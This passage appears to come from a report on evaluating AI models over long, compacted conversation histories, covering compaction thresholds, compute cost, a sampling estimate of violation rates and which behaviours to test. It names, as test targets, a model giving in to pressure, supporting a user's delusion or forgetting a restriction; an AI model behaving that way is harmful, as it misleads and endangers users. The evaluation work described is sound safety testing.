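Compaction needs its own test even if every other result is reassuring, because in long sessions users get a model working from a compacted history. Anthropic's API service had a default compaction threshold of 150,000 tokens in May 2026, so a test with a full 400,000-token history would have used a context that the service would already have shortened. Such a test can help explain a failure, but it doesn't measure the risk to users whose sessions are compacted.

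The full comparison takes a lot of compute. With 100 histories of 300,000 tokens each and ten replies per history, the model must process 300 million tokens in the full-history arm, compared with 3 million if it uses summaries of 3,000 tokens. The ten replies to each history share the same long beginning, so the server can avoid most of the work by reusing its key-value cache. The summarizer also has to read the whole history to write each new summary, so testing with summaries saves the most compute when testers store and reuse them.

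A tester can run the short test on many conversations and the full comparison on a small random sample of them. Suppose the violation rate is 5% in 5,000 conversations with summaries, and replacing the summary with the full history raises the rate by 4 percentage points in a sample of 96. The best estimate of the violation rate with full histories is then 9%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points under the earlier assumptions. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small sample, so further spending should go towards enlarging that sample.

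Running the full test on every behaviour would be too expensive. The best candidates are behaviours that could cause serious harm and plausibly depend on the conversation, such as giving in to pressure, supporting a delusion or forgetting a restriction. For a request that models refuse with or without a conversation history, a smaller check is probably enough. Training can remove or create an effect of the history, so a developer would have to repeat at least the smaller check for each new model, and again whenever the summarizer changes.
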